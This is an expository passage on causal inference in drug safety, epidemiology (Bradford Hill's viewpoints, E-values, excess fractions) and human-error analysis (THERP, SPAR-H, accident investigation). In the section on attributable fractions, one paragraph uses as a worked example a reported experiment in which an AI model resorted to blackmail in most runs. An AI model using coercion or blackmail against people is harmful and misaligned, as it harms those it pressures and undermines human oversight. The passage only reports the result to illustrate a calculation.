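| Met all major conditions | 35 of 53 (66%) | 48 of 55 (87%) |
| Met all major and minor conditions | 31 of 53 (58%) | 34 of 55 (62%) |

The most common major fault was studying a sustained exposure, such as long-term treatment for high blood pressure. Among the 48 case series that met the major conditions, six did not account for events that change later exposure. Eight studied an event that can kill the patient, such as a heart attack or stroke, without accounting for death ending the observation.

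A study that breaks a condition may still come close to the right answer, as happened in the simulation of a trend in drug use. But Gault and colleagues counted a condition as met whenever they couldn't tell whether it was. They couldn't establish whether use of the drug had been rising or falling for 22 of the 35 case-crossover studies they counted as meeting the major conditions, so the share that actually met every condition may be well below 58%.

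## Comparing populations and weighing an association by Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Lung cancer usually develops after decades of smoking, so researchers can't compare a smoker's exposed weeks with her unexposed ones. They have to compare smokers with other people, who may differ in many ways besides smoking. How much they can learn depends on whom they include and which other explanations they can rule out.

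### Comparing reports with other reports

The weakest comparison uses only the voluntary reports that doctors and patients send to drug-safety centres. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and 99,000 reports about other drugs, 200 of which mention it. The ratio is

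(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 99,000) ≈ 9.9

It is tempting to conclude that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, but nobody has counted the people who took it. The 20 reports may come from 20,000 users or from two million, and the ratio is 9.9 either way. It also depends on reports that have nothing to do with the liver. If the drug caused fewer rashes and headaches and therefore had only 500 reports in total, the same 20 cases would give a ratio of 19.8. The drug would be safer but look twice as dangerous. If a newspaper story led doctors to report 40 cases of liver failure instead of 20, the ratio would rise to about 19, although no more patients had fallen ill. (An AI company that collects complaints about its agents without counting the tasks they perform has the same problem.)

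The patients' disease can also produce a high ratio. One published analysis linked sacubitril/valsartan to sudden cardiac death. Doctors prescribe this drug for heart failure, which can itself cause sudden death, and at least three studies had examined whether the drug *prevents* such deaths.

*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 suspicions, including this one, that all came from comparing proportions of reports. A search of the wider medical literature found no study confirming any of them, and one study of antiviral drugs suspected of causing miscarriage found no association with bad birth outcomes. Anyone with a public database and an online calculator can now quickly compare hundreds of drugs and events, and some high ratios will appear by chance.

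Researchers have also checked reporting ratios against better evidence. The ratios correlated only weakly with the findings of systematic reviews for 125 adverse effects of six drugs. They correlated well with the relative risks in observational studies for 15 reactions that had already led European regulators to act, but this test was easier because the researchers chose reactions they already knew to be important.

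A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate further. According to its *Clinical assessment*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre examines the individual reports and the scientific literature, and uses Bradford Hill's viewpoints to judge whether a series of cases, taken as a whole, suggests that the drug is the cause.

### Why a strong association is hard to explain away

Hill put the strength of the association first among his nine viewpoints. His oldest example was the high rate of scrotal cancer among chimney sweeps, which the surgeon Percivall Pott recognised in the eighteenth century. Even in the early twentieth century, sweeps died of it at about 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils.

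Hill measured strength by the ratio between two rates, not the difference. He and Richard Doll had followed British doctors and recorded how many died of lung cancer:

| Cigarettes a day | Lung-cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Ratio to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1 to 14 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 15 to 24 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 |

Even among the heaviest smokers, only about two extra doctors per thousand died of lung cancer each year. That difference is the right figure for estimating how many deaths smoking causes, but Hill thought the ratios of 8, 20 and 32 were far more informative for judging whether smoking causes them at all.

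A hidden confounder has to be very powerful to produce a large ratio. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959. If smoking were harmless and such a gene explained why smokers die of lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nine times would be enough only if nobody without the gene got the disease, since each group's death rate would then be proportional to its share of carriers. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine, because even if every smoker and no non-smoker carried it, the ratio between the groups could not exceed the gene's own effect. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits this argument with putting an end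 to Fisher's hypothesis.

A gene that only just met both conditions would still be too weak. Suppose every smoker carries it but only one non-smoker in nine does, and it raises a person's risk from 1 to 9. The smokers' average risk is 9 and the non-smokers' is (9 + 8 × 1) ÷ 9, or about 1.9, so the ratio is only about 4.8.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a general limit. If a confounder is at most *A* times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most *B*, then the largest relative risk it can produce on its own is

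*A* × *B* ÷ (*A* + *B* − 1)

The limit also holds for several confounders together, if *A* and *B* describe their combined strength. Setting *A* equal to *B* gives the strength that a confounder needs on both sides to explain away an observed relative risk (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that VanderWeele and Ding later named this figure the *E-value*. It is about 17.5 for a relative risk of 9 and about 3.4 for a relative risk of 2. If a confounder's association with either the exposure or the outcome is weaker than the E-value, its association with the other must be stronger than the E-value for it to fully explain the observed association.

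Ding and VanderWeele applied the method to an early American study by Hammond and Horn, which had found a relative risk of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer (95% confidence interval 8.02 to 14.36). The E-value is 20.95, and a confounder would need a strength of 15.52 to explain away even the lower end of the interval. Weak associations are much easier to explain away. If a study finds a relative risk of 2.1 (1.4 to 3.1), a confounder with strengths of 2.5 and 3.5 could reduce it to 1.2, with an interval that starts at 0.8, so the exposure might have no effect.

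The E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough confounder exists, so someone who knows the subject has to judge that. It also deals only with confounding. For instance, if sick people remember their past exposures better than healthy people do, a study can find a strong association without any confounder.

Hill warned against dismissing an association because it is weak. Few people who carry the meningococcus develop meningitis, and few workers exposed to rat urine catch Weil's disease, but the bacterium and the exposure are real causes. The relative risk also depends on how common the outcome is without the exposure. An exposure that adds ten cases per thousand people has a relative risk of 11 where the background rate is one per thousand, but only 1.1 where it is a hundred per thousand.

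### The other eight viewpoints

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compares Hill's viewpoints with three newer methods. Causal diagrams use arrows to show which factors researchers believe affect which others. Causal pies show combinations of factors that together are enough to produce an outcome. GRADE is a widely used system for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is. It starts by rating randomised trials as high-certainty evidence and other studies as low, then moves the rating up or down. It treats a relative risk between 2 and 5 as a large effect, which can raise the rating by one level. At a relative risk of 2, a confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by a relative risk of 3.4 each could explain the whole association.

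**Consistency.** Hill asked whether different researchers had found the association in different places and circumstances. For smoking and lung cancer, 29 studies that looked back from the disease and 7 that followed people forward had given broadly the same answer. He put less weight on repeating the same kind of study, since it may repeat the same mistake. For example, researchers might ask patients admitted with an ulcer about recent crises at home, and compare them with patients admitted for a hernia operation. A man with a perforated ulcer must go to hospital even during a crisis at home, but a man with a hernia can put off his operation. The hernia patients will therefore report fewer recent crises each time the study is repeated.

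GRADE instead lowers the rating when results differ for no known reason, but doesn't raise it when they agree. But differing results don't always count against a cause. In Shimonovich and colleagues' invented data on tuberculosis, overcrowding multiplies the risk by 3.5 in one population and by 2.0 in another because it interacts with unmeasured factors.

**Specificity.** An association is specific if the exposure goes with one outcome and not with others. Hill's example was again the Welsh nickel refinery, where only lung and nasal cancer killed more people than expected:

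| Cause of death | Observed | Expected at national rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, 1929–1938 | 16 | About 1 |
| Nasal cancer, 1929–1938 | 11 | Less than 1 |
| All other cancers, 1929–1938 | 11 | 10 to 11 |
| All other causes, 1929–1938 | 67 | 72 |
| Lung cancer, 1948–1956 | 48 | 10 |
| Nasal cancer, 1948–1956 | 13 | 0.1 |

The workers did not die more often than the rest of the country from other causes, as they should have if they had simply been poorer or less healthy. By the E-value formula, a confounder could have explained the sixteen early lung cancers only if it were linked to both the work and lung cancer by risk ratios of about 31. Hill knew of no similar investigation, so he could not check whether the result had been repeated. No one had identified the substance responsible, and animal experiments had given no clue until shortly before, but he saw no difficulty in reaching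 a verdict.

A cause can nevertheless have many effects. Contaminated milk spreads scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, and Hill pointed out that insisting on a single disease would have delayed action against the dairy. Shimonovich and colleagues think specificity is too rare to be of much use, and instead recommend looking for a *negative control*, an outcome that the exposure cannot cause but the suspected confounder can. Suppose researchers want to know whether alcohol contributes to tuberculosis, but worry that heavy drinkers live in more crowded homes. Alcohol does not cause head lice, but crowding helps them spread. If drinkers still have more head lice after the researchers adjust for crowding, the adjustment has failed and the result for tuberculosis is suspect too.

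**Temporality** means that the cause comes before the effect, which can be hard to establish when a disease develops slowly. Hill asked whether some occupations promote tuberculosis or whether people prone to it, or already infected, choose those occupations. An undiagnosed illness can also change behaviour. Tuberculosis, for instance, might isolate people socially and lead them to drink. To test this, researchers need to know who was already ill when they started drinking.

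**Biological gradient.** Among the British doctors, deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Hill thought this added a great deal to the comparison of smokers with non-smokers. If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, the case would have been weaker, though smoking might still have been the cause through a more complicated relationship. Under GRADE, a gradient also raises the rating of the evidence. Shimonovich and colleagues are more sceptical, because a confounder can easily produce a gradient. If people who drink more also live in more crowded homes, tuberculosis will be more common among heavier drinkers even if alcohol plays no part. Real causes can also lack a gradient. An allergen, for example, may have no effect below some threshold.

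On **plausibility**, Hill thought a biological explanation for the association was helpful but not required, a position some philosophers of medicine dispute. He quoted a nineteenth-century essay that ridiculed blaming typhus on the vermin aboard an emigrant ship, although body lice do spread the disease.

**Coherence.** A causal explanation should not seriously conflict with what is already known about the disease. Lung cancer had become more common as smoking spread, and it was more common in men, who smoked more. Researchers had also found changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and substances in smoke that cause skin cancer in laboratory animals. Hill did not think such laboratory findings were necessary, since arsenic causes skin cancer in people but nobody had shown that it does so in other animals. Shimonovich and colleagues find this viewpoint hard to separate from plausibility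 and doubt that it adds much.

**Experiment.** Hill thought the strongest support might come from acting on the suspicion and seeing whether the harm became less frequent. The changes at the nickel refinery in 1923 provided much the same evidence as an experiment, although nobody made them to test a theory about cancer. The men who started work afterwards escaped nasal cancer. They had had less time to develop it than the older workers, but by 1956 the first of them had been exposed for up to 33 years.

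**Analogy.** Because thalidomide and rubella can both damage a fetus, Hill would have accepted weaker evidence that another drug or virus does too. Shimonovich and colleagues see little use for analogy. It can also mislead, and memories of thalidomide may have made Bendectin seem more dangerous than it was.

### No viewpoint is a requirement

Hill required none of the nine viewpoints, and he didn't think any of them could settle the question alone. He used them to ask whether some other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. Rosner (2015) notes that Hill never called them "criteria", although American lawyers sometimes use them as tests when they try to have an opposing expert disqualified. Later writers have also added requirements. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, published in August 2026, reports that Hill required none of the viewpoints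 "except temporality". Hill did not make that exception, although it is sensible because an effect can't come before its cause.

Hill also did not require a test of statistical significance, which can help to rule out chance but not confounding or bad measurement. In the 1920s he compared Lancashire mill workers who cleaned raw cotton with colleagues less exposed to the dust. Between the ages of 30 and 60, the cleaners had more than three times as much respiratory illness but no more illness of other kinds. He published 36 tables and, as far as he could later find, no significance tests. He also complained that researchers too often treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as proof of no difference.

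Hill let the evidence needed for action depend on the cost of being wrong. He gave no formula, but a simple rule captures the idea. A restriction is worthwhile if the probability that the exposure is harmful exceeds

cost of a needless restriction ÷ (cost of a needless restriction + cost of failing to restrict a harmful exposure)

If failing to restrict a harmful drug would be 19 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the threshold for restriction is a probability of harm of 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Rosner attributes Hill's leniency about the evidence needed to restrict morning-sickness drugs to how terrible the harm could be. Hill's stated reason was that a mistaken restriction would do little damage. Both considerations lower the threshold without making the drug more likely to be harmful, so a regulator can be right to restrict a drug without believing that it probably does harm.

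### Hormone therapy and heart disease

An association can look convincing from several viewpoints and still mislead. Many observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause than among women who did not. The finding was consistent, and it seemed plausible because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels. It also fitted the fact that women before the menopause have less heart disease than men of the same age. Doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect women's hearts.

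The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo. In 2002 its researchers stopped the trial of combined oestrogen and progestin early. The treatment had not protected the women against heart disease and appeared to have slightly increased their risk, at least at first.

The women who chose hormones in the earlier studies tended to be richer, better educated and healthier than those who didn't, and they saw doctors more often. The researchers could adjust for only some of these differences. The E-value formula works for a protective association if the relative risk is inverted, so even an apparent halving of risk has an E-value of only 3.4. Several moderate advantages that tend to occur together could plausibly have that combined strength. Many of the studies shared this weakness, so their agreement was much less reassuring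 than it looked.

Confounding was probably only part of the explanation. Many women in the observational studies had already taken hormones for some time when researchers began to follow them. Any who had a heart attack soon after starting were likely to be missing, which would have hidden an early increase in risk. The women in the trial were also older on average than those who usually start hormones, so their results may not apply to women who start around the menopause. Still, the trial showed that doctors could not rely on the earlier studies to justify giving older women hormones to prevent heart disease.

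### From a population to one case

Suppose researchers have ruled out bias and confounding and established that an exposure raises the rate of a disease. A court may then want to know whether it caused the disease in one particular person. The usual calculation starts from the *excess fraction*, the share of cases among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure:

excess fraction = 1 − 1 ÷ RR

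The excess fraction is one half when the relative risk is 2. Courts therefore use a relative risk above 2 as a rule of thumb for causation in civil cases, where a claimant must show that her account is more likely true than not, according to *Causality and Association* (2007). The chances of fifteen in sixteen for the refinery's lung cancers and 77% for collisions after phone calls were also excess fractions.

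Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, showed that the excess fraction can be far below the probability that the exposure contributed to a case. They imagined a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. No cases occur in the first five years, and six occur in the last five. The relative risk is 24 ÷ 18, or about 1.33, and the excess fraction is 25%.

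Two different processes could produce these figures. The radiation might have caused harmful mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the others, in which case it caused a quarter of the leukaemias. Or it might have brought on every case five years early. Without it, the six soldiers who fell ill in the last five years would still have been healthy at the end of the 20 years, and the other 18 would still have fallen ill within that time, but later. The radiation would then have contributed to all 24 leukaemias. Even a perfect comparison group could not distinguish the two processes, because it would show only that 18 cases were expected.

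The gap can be wide even at a relative risk of 2. If an exposure halves the remaining life of everyone exposed to it, and death rates would otherwise stay constant over time, it doubles the death rate. The formula gives 50%, although the exposure hastened every death.

The difference matters in court because, as Höfler (2005) explains in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't responsible. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about the formula in general. When the relative risk is below 2, the probability of causation may still exceed 50%, but nobody can be sure that it does. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, called confusing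 the two quantities one of the most common errors experts make, and reported that the error had entered legal precedents and legislation.

The excess fraction is still useful as a minimum, and if the outcome is common, the same figures also give a maximum. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) sets out both limits. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when its prompt told it to consider its goals, and in 18% without that instruction. If each run with the instruction would have had a definite outcome without it, then in every 100 such runs the instruction caused at least 68 cases of blackmail (86 − 18), or 79% of the 86. It caused at most 82, or 95% of the 86, because in the other 18 runs the model would have resorted to blackmail anyway. So if the model blackmails someone in a run with the instruction, the probability that the instruction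 was responsible is between 79% and 95%.

For a rare disease, the maximum is normally 100%, so it doesn't narrow the range. To narrow it, researchers would have to know how many people fell ill sooner because of the exposure but would have fallen ill eventually without it. Höfler notes that this requires a biological model of how the disease progresses, which is seldom available.

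## Contributing factors in the investigation of human error

When an operator at a nuclear plant opens the wrong valve, investigators can rarely count how often comparable operators make the same mistake under better conditions. They usually look for conditions that could have made the mistake more likely, such as a confusing label or a night without sleep. A *performance-shaping factor* is a condition of the task, person or workplace that raises or lowers the probability of human error. Engineers first listed such factors to predict errors, and investigators now use similar lists to explain past errors.

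### Predicting errors at nuclear plants

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories published an early method for predicting human error, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1963. A US federal study of reactor safety used his approach in 1975, and the full version appeared in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst divides a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each step in a table, and adjusts it for the conditions. According to these tables, an operator picks the wrong valve about once in 1,000 attempts if the valves are clearly labelled, and about once in 100 if the labels are ambiguous. The handbook is also meant to help engineers recognise equipment and procedures that make mistakes more likely.

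A THERP analysis takes a lot of training and time. In 1995 engineers in Idaho produced a simpler method, now called SPAR-H, for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its current manual dates from 2005. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the method's numbers to their sources, and *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it.

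### SPAR-H step by step

The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act. Its base error probability is 0.01, which is THERP's estimate of the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after 30 minutes. The base error probability for an action, such as turning a dial, is 0.001.

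She then rates eight factors. Each has several levels, and most levels have a multiplier. The table shows one adverse level of each factor:

| Factor | Adverse level | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | Highly complex | 5 | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Procedures | Available but poor | 5 | 5 |
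| Equipment and displays | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor | 2 | 5 |

The multiplier is 50 if the crew needs a procedure and has none, and the method treats an error as certain if there is too little time to do the job. Favourable conditions have multipliers below 1.

A factor keeps a multiplier of 1 unless the analyst has enough information to judge it and thinks it had a significant influence. Missing information therefore counts as normal conditions, much as "do not know" scores zero on the Naranjo scale. The analyst also has to avoid counting one influence twice. If a crew runs short of time only because its task is complex, for example, Whaley and colleagues advise deciding whether time or complexity was the main difficulty and rating only that one as adverse.

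Next she multiplies. Imagine a crew near the end of a long shift that faces an unexpected alarm with an ambiguous written procedure. Stress is high (2), the procedure is poor (5) and the crew is tired (5). The probability that the crew gets the diagnosis wrong is

0.01 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 0.5

Multiplication can also give impossible results. An inexperienced crew (10) without a procedure (50) would have an error probability of 5. The method therefore includes a correction, in which *M* is the product of the multipliers:

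corrected probability = (base × *M*) ÷ [base × (*M* − 1) + 1]

For the tired crew this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 49 + 1), or about 0.34. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability, as the Bayesian method for drug reactions does. Base odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, which is the same probability, and no multiplier can push the probability above 1.

The 2005 manual applies the correction whenever three or more factors are adverse. Whaley and colleagues apply it only if the uncorrected result would exceed 1, so they would leave the crew's error probability at 0.5. Oddly, under the manual's rule, adding a third adverse factor can leave the probability almost unchanged. A tired crew (5) with little experience (10) has two adverse factors and an error probability of 0.5. If the crew is also under high stress (2), the correction applies and the probability is still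 0.50.

The same conditions also raise the probability of an error in carrying out the response from 0.001 to about 0.05. The probability of an error in the diagnosis, the response or both is about 0.37.

If a crew could make several errors in a row, the analyst considers whether one makes the next more likely, because people who have misunderstood a situation tend to keep acting on that misunderstanding. Whaley and colleagues also suggest that she should not put the probability of any single error below 1 in 100,000. A man in his forties has about a one in a million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour, and once the calculated probability of an error is that small, such remote possibilities matter as much as the error she is predicting.

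HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1988, relies more on the analyst's judgement. The analyst chooses a general type of task, which determines the base probability of error, and then decides how strongly each adverse condition applies. If a condition can multiply that probability by at most 11 and the analyst thinks it is present at half strength, its multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 6.

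### Where the multipliers come from

Some SPAR-H multipliers have a clear source. Those for complexity are based on THERP's figures for crews who face several alarms at once. In those figures, an error is twice as likely with four alarms as with three, and five times as likely with six.

Other multipliers are supported by much less evidence. In 1995 the developers found little evidence about operators who were unfit for duty, so they chose a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25. A 1999 revision introduced the current multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness, using HEART as a guide. The multipliers for favourable conditions came mostly from expert judgement. For a diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 0.25 and SPAR-H gives 0.05. Few data exist to show which is more accurate, because experiments that put people under extreme stress are difficult and ethically doubtful.

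Boring and Blackman concede that the factors may not combine by multiplication and may not be independent. Groth (2009), in a doctoral thesis, reports that lists of factors range from a few to more than fifty, that the factors overlap in almost every list, and that few methods allow for this. The question is still a practical one for regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how its newer method combines factors. (With an AI agent, a developer could measure a combination directly by running the agent many times with each condition present and absent.)

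### From a predicted rate to one accident

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes predicting errors in a situation nobody has yet encountered from reviewing an incident to find its cause. The same list of factors can serve both purposes, but a multiplier is a general causal claim, and explaining an incident requires a causal claim about that particular case.

Suppose the crew in the example got the diagnosis wrong. If the multipliers are correct, a rested crew's error probability would have been 0.1 instead of 0.34. By the excess-fraction formula, about 70% of such errors would not have happened without the fatigue. The figure is also about 70% for the poor procedure, which has the same multiplier, and about 25% for stress.

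These percentages add up to well over 100, so they can't be shares of the blame. They overlap because some errors need two conditions together. For example, a tired crew might misinterpret an ambiguous procedure when either rest or clearer wording would have prevented the error. Both fatigue and the procedure then pass the counterfactual test.

### Was the operator tired, and did it matter?

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada investigates air, marine, rail and pipeline accidents, but does not assign fault or legal liability. Fox (2018), then the board's chair, explained in *Presentation to Fatigue Forum 2018* that the board asks whether fatigue was present and whether it affected performance. Its American counterpart, the National Transportation Safety Board, also treats these as separate questions.

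Canadian investigators check six risk factors to determine whether fatigue was present: recent sleep loss, long-term sleep loss, many continuous hours awake, work at hours when the body is normally asleep, sleep disorders, and other medical or psychological conditions. Much of this information comes from work schedules and the operator's memory of his sleep.

For the question about performance, investigators ask whether the operator behaved in a way that fatigue produces. Tired people react slowly and lose track of what they are doing, so a missed signal fits fatigue better than a broken brake does.

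OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication, describes how the board applied the test to the tanker *Nanny*, which touched bottom in Chesterfield Inlet in northern Canada and damaged its ballast tanks. The master had ordered the helmsman several times to steer to port, but the helmsman had steered to starboard. The investigators examined hours of work, rest and sleep and concluded that both men were fatigued; the master, for example, had been awake for 13.5 hours. They also found that fatigue had contributed to the accident.

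Neither step is conclusive by itself. Anyone who gets up at seven in the morning has been awake for 13.5 hours by half past eight in the evening, so the master's 13.5 hours awake are weak evidence of fatigue without the other risk factors. The helmsman made the wrong turn, so the master's fatigue matters only if he would otherwise have noticed the turn and corrected it sooner.

A tired helmsman could plausibly confuse port and starboard, but rested people do too. Suppose that wrong-way turns make up 20% of the steering errors caused by fatigue and 10% of those caused by other things. Observing a wrong-way turn then only doubles the odds that fatigue was responsible. The test would be more informative if investigators knew how often rested crews make each type of error.

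The Transportation Safety Board of Canada words its findings on fatigue carefully. Its *TSB fatigue-related findings, 1990–2018* lists 91 investigations in which the board identified fatigue as a cause, a contributing factor or a source of risk. In one, into the death of a railway employee in Quebec in 2017, the board found it likely that a yard helper's fatigue "contributed to the incorrect alignment" of a track switch.

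That finding implies that a rested helper would probably have set the switch correctly. It does not imply that fatigue was enough on its own, or that it mattered more than the other conditions. The finding concerns only why the switch was set wrongly, and linking the switch to the death requires separate evidence.

The board lists causes and contributing factors separately from "findings as to risk", which concern conditions that could lead to an accident, whether or not they played a part in the one under investigation. The 91 investigations include both categories, so the total is not a count of accidents caused by fatigue.

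The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Statement from the Chair on fatigue management* reports that fatigue was a contributing factor or a risk in 20% of the freight-train accidents since 1994 in which the board identified human factors as an issue. Crews are also tired on many trips that end safely, so this figure alone does not show how dangerous fatigue is. If 20% of crews on ordinary trips were equally tired, fatigue would not be associated with accidents. A case-crossover study could compare operators' sleep before an accident with the same operators' sleep before safe trips. The board also fully investigates only about 1% of reported railway occurrences, and these are unlikely to be typical.

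### Testing the predictions in simulators

Researchers have tested methods such as SPAR-H by comparing their predictions with the performance of real crews. In the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how crews would handle emergencies in a nuclear plant simulator at Halden in Norway. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the study covered nine actions after a steam-generator tube ruptured and four after the loss of the water supply that removes heat from the reactor. The researchers compared both the predicted error probabilities and the analysts' reasons for them with the crews' performance.

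The numerical predictions were often poor. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, they were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another case, with a spread of almost a factor of a thousand. The quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance on how to apply them.

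The international study did not establish how much of the variation came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with crews in an American plant's simulator. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) combines the two studies and includes comparisons between teams using the same method. If two such teams analyse the same emergency and reach different probabilities, the difference must come from their judgement. Assessments of drug reactions also vary with the assessor's judgement.

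Simulators can only test fairly high error probabilities. Suppose 20 crews all perform an action correctly. This would happen about 5% of the time even if the true error probability were 14% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Twenty successes therefore can't show whether a prediction of 1 in 100 is better than one of 1 in 1,000, and most SPAR-H predictions for ordinary conditions are in that range.

Given these results, the 70% figure for the tired crew should be read only as an illustration of the reasoning. An analyst whose probability is wrong by a factor of ten may still be right that fatigue and the ambiguous procedure were the main difficulties. Accordingly, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final report on the international study considers more than numerical accuracy in assessing the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

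### How the outcome colours the judgement

Accident investigators almost always know the outcome before they judge what people did. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested how this knowledge affects expert reviewers' judgments. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in the outcome, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse, and assigned the versions to the reviewers at random.

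When a case was changed so that a temporary injury became permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 cases, the reviewers judged identical care more harshly when the outcome was worse.

A reviewer could reasonably treat a permanent injury as evidence of poor care, since a short case summary may omit the doctor's mistakes. This may explain part of the result. But outcome bias also appeared in psychological experiments in which people understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. Some let the outcome affect their verdict even though they said it should not.

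Knowing the outcome does not always bias judgment. When researchers changed the patient's outcome in descriptions of malpractice cases, primary care doctors hardly changed their opinions about whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's symptoms affected their answers much more. Perhaps it is easier to ignore the outcome when answering a specific question than when rating care in general.

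A severe accident can make an ordinary decision look like a serious error, which investigators may then mistake for the cause. If the *Nanny* had spilled her cargo, the helmsman's turn might have looked like a worse error, even though the turn itself would have been the same. One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome judge whether the decision was reasonable, using only what the operator knew at the time.

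### Finding what the manual looks for

Investigators' instructions also influence which factors they look for. Lundberg and colleagues examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. Every manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several chains of causes lead to the accident. The manuals generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information.

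Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that these causes tend to become the problems people fix. The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on a reading of investigation manuals. A direct test would be to have separate teams investigate the same accident with different manuals, then compare their findings.

Whaley and colleagues note that fitness for duty in SPAR-H includes illness, boredom, drugs and family problems, but event reports rarely mention these, so fatigue is the fitness problem people cite most often. Fatigue may appear so often partly because it is easy to document.

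The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, one of the main critics of conventional investigations, objects to their methods as well as their choice of factors. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) surveyed the available methods for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, because the country's nuclear industry had used the same method since the 1990s. Hollnagel and Speziali argue that the method should suit the system. Tracing a failure back to a root cause may work for a system whose parts interact little and whose operation people can fully describe, but not for a nuclear plant.

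An article from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, argues that most investigation methods assume that one thing simply causes another, and that this is no longer enough for plants in which people, organisations and equipment constantly affect each other. On this view, an accident can result from an unusual combination of ordinary actions, none of which was a failure.

Sidney Dekker, another critic, objects to ending an investigation with human error. He regards the error as a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, and therefore as the starting point for an investigation. In his view, a finding that the crew "lost situation awareness" only gives the error a more technical name. He wants investigators to ask why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time, and how their tools, tasks and organisation contributed.

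This is a strong objection to some uses of factor lists, but not all. Most of the factors in SPAR-H describe the crew's situation, such as its procedures and displays, and THERP's developers wanted engineers to find and improve equipment that makes errors likely. An investigator who asks about sleep in every case will also discover fatigue that a less systematic colleague would miss. And an analyst who uses a list has to make definite claims, which others can test much more easily than an explanation in which everything in the plant affected everything else. For example, analysts had written down their numerical predictions in advance, so researchers could establish that the predictions were often wrong.

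The critics are more persuasive about conditions that share a cause. Suppose a company has too few operators, so they work longer shifts and nobody has time to update the procedures. An investigator working through a list of factors may record fatigue and a poor procedure as separate problems and recommend a new shift schedule and a clearer document, but the staff shortage will soon undermine both. SPAR-H covers staffing under "work processes", which Whaley and colleagues call a "catch-all" factor, but the investigator still has to think to look there.

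## What operators say about their errors, and what models say about theirs

To find out why a crew's actions made sense at the time, investigators can ask each operator what they saw, knew, intended and expected. A ship's instruments can show that a helmsman turned the wrong way, as the one on the *Nanny* did, but not whether he misheard the order or heard it correctly and made a slip. Repeating every order aloud would expose a misheard order, but it may not stop a tired helmsman from turning the wrong way by mistake.

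An AI agent can also describe its own failure, usually within seconds and in fluent prose. A sincere-sounding account from a person or a model can be accurate about what happened but wrong about why it happened.

### Helping an operator remember

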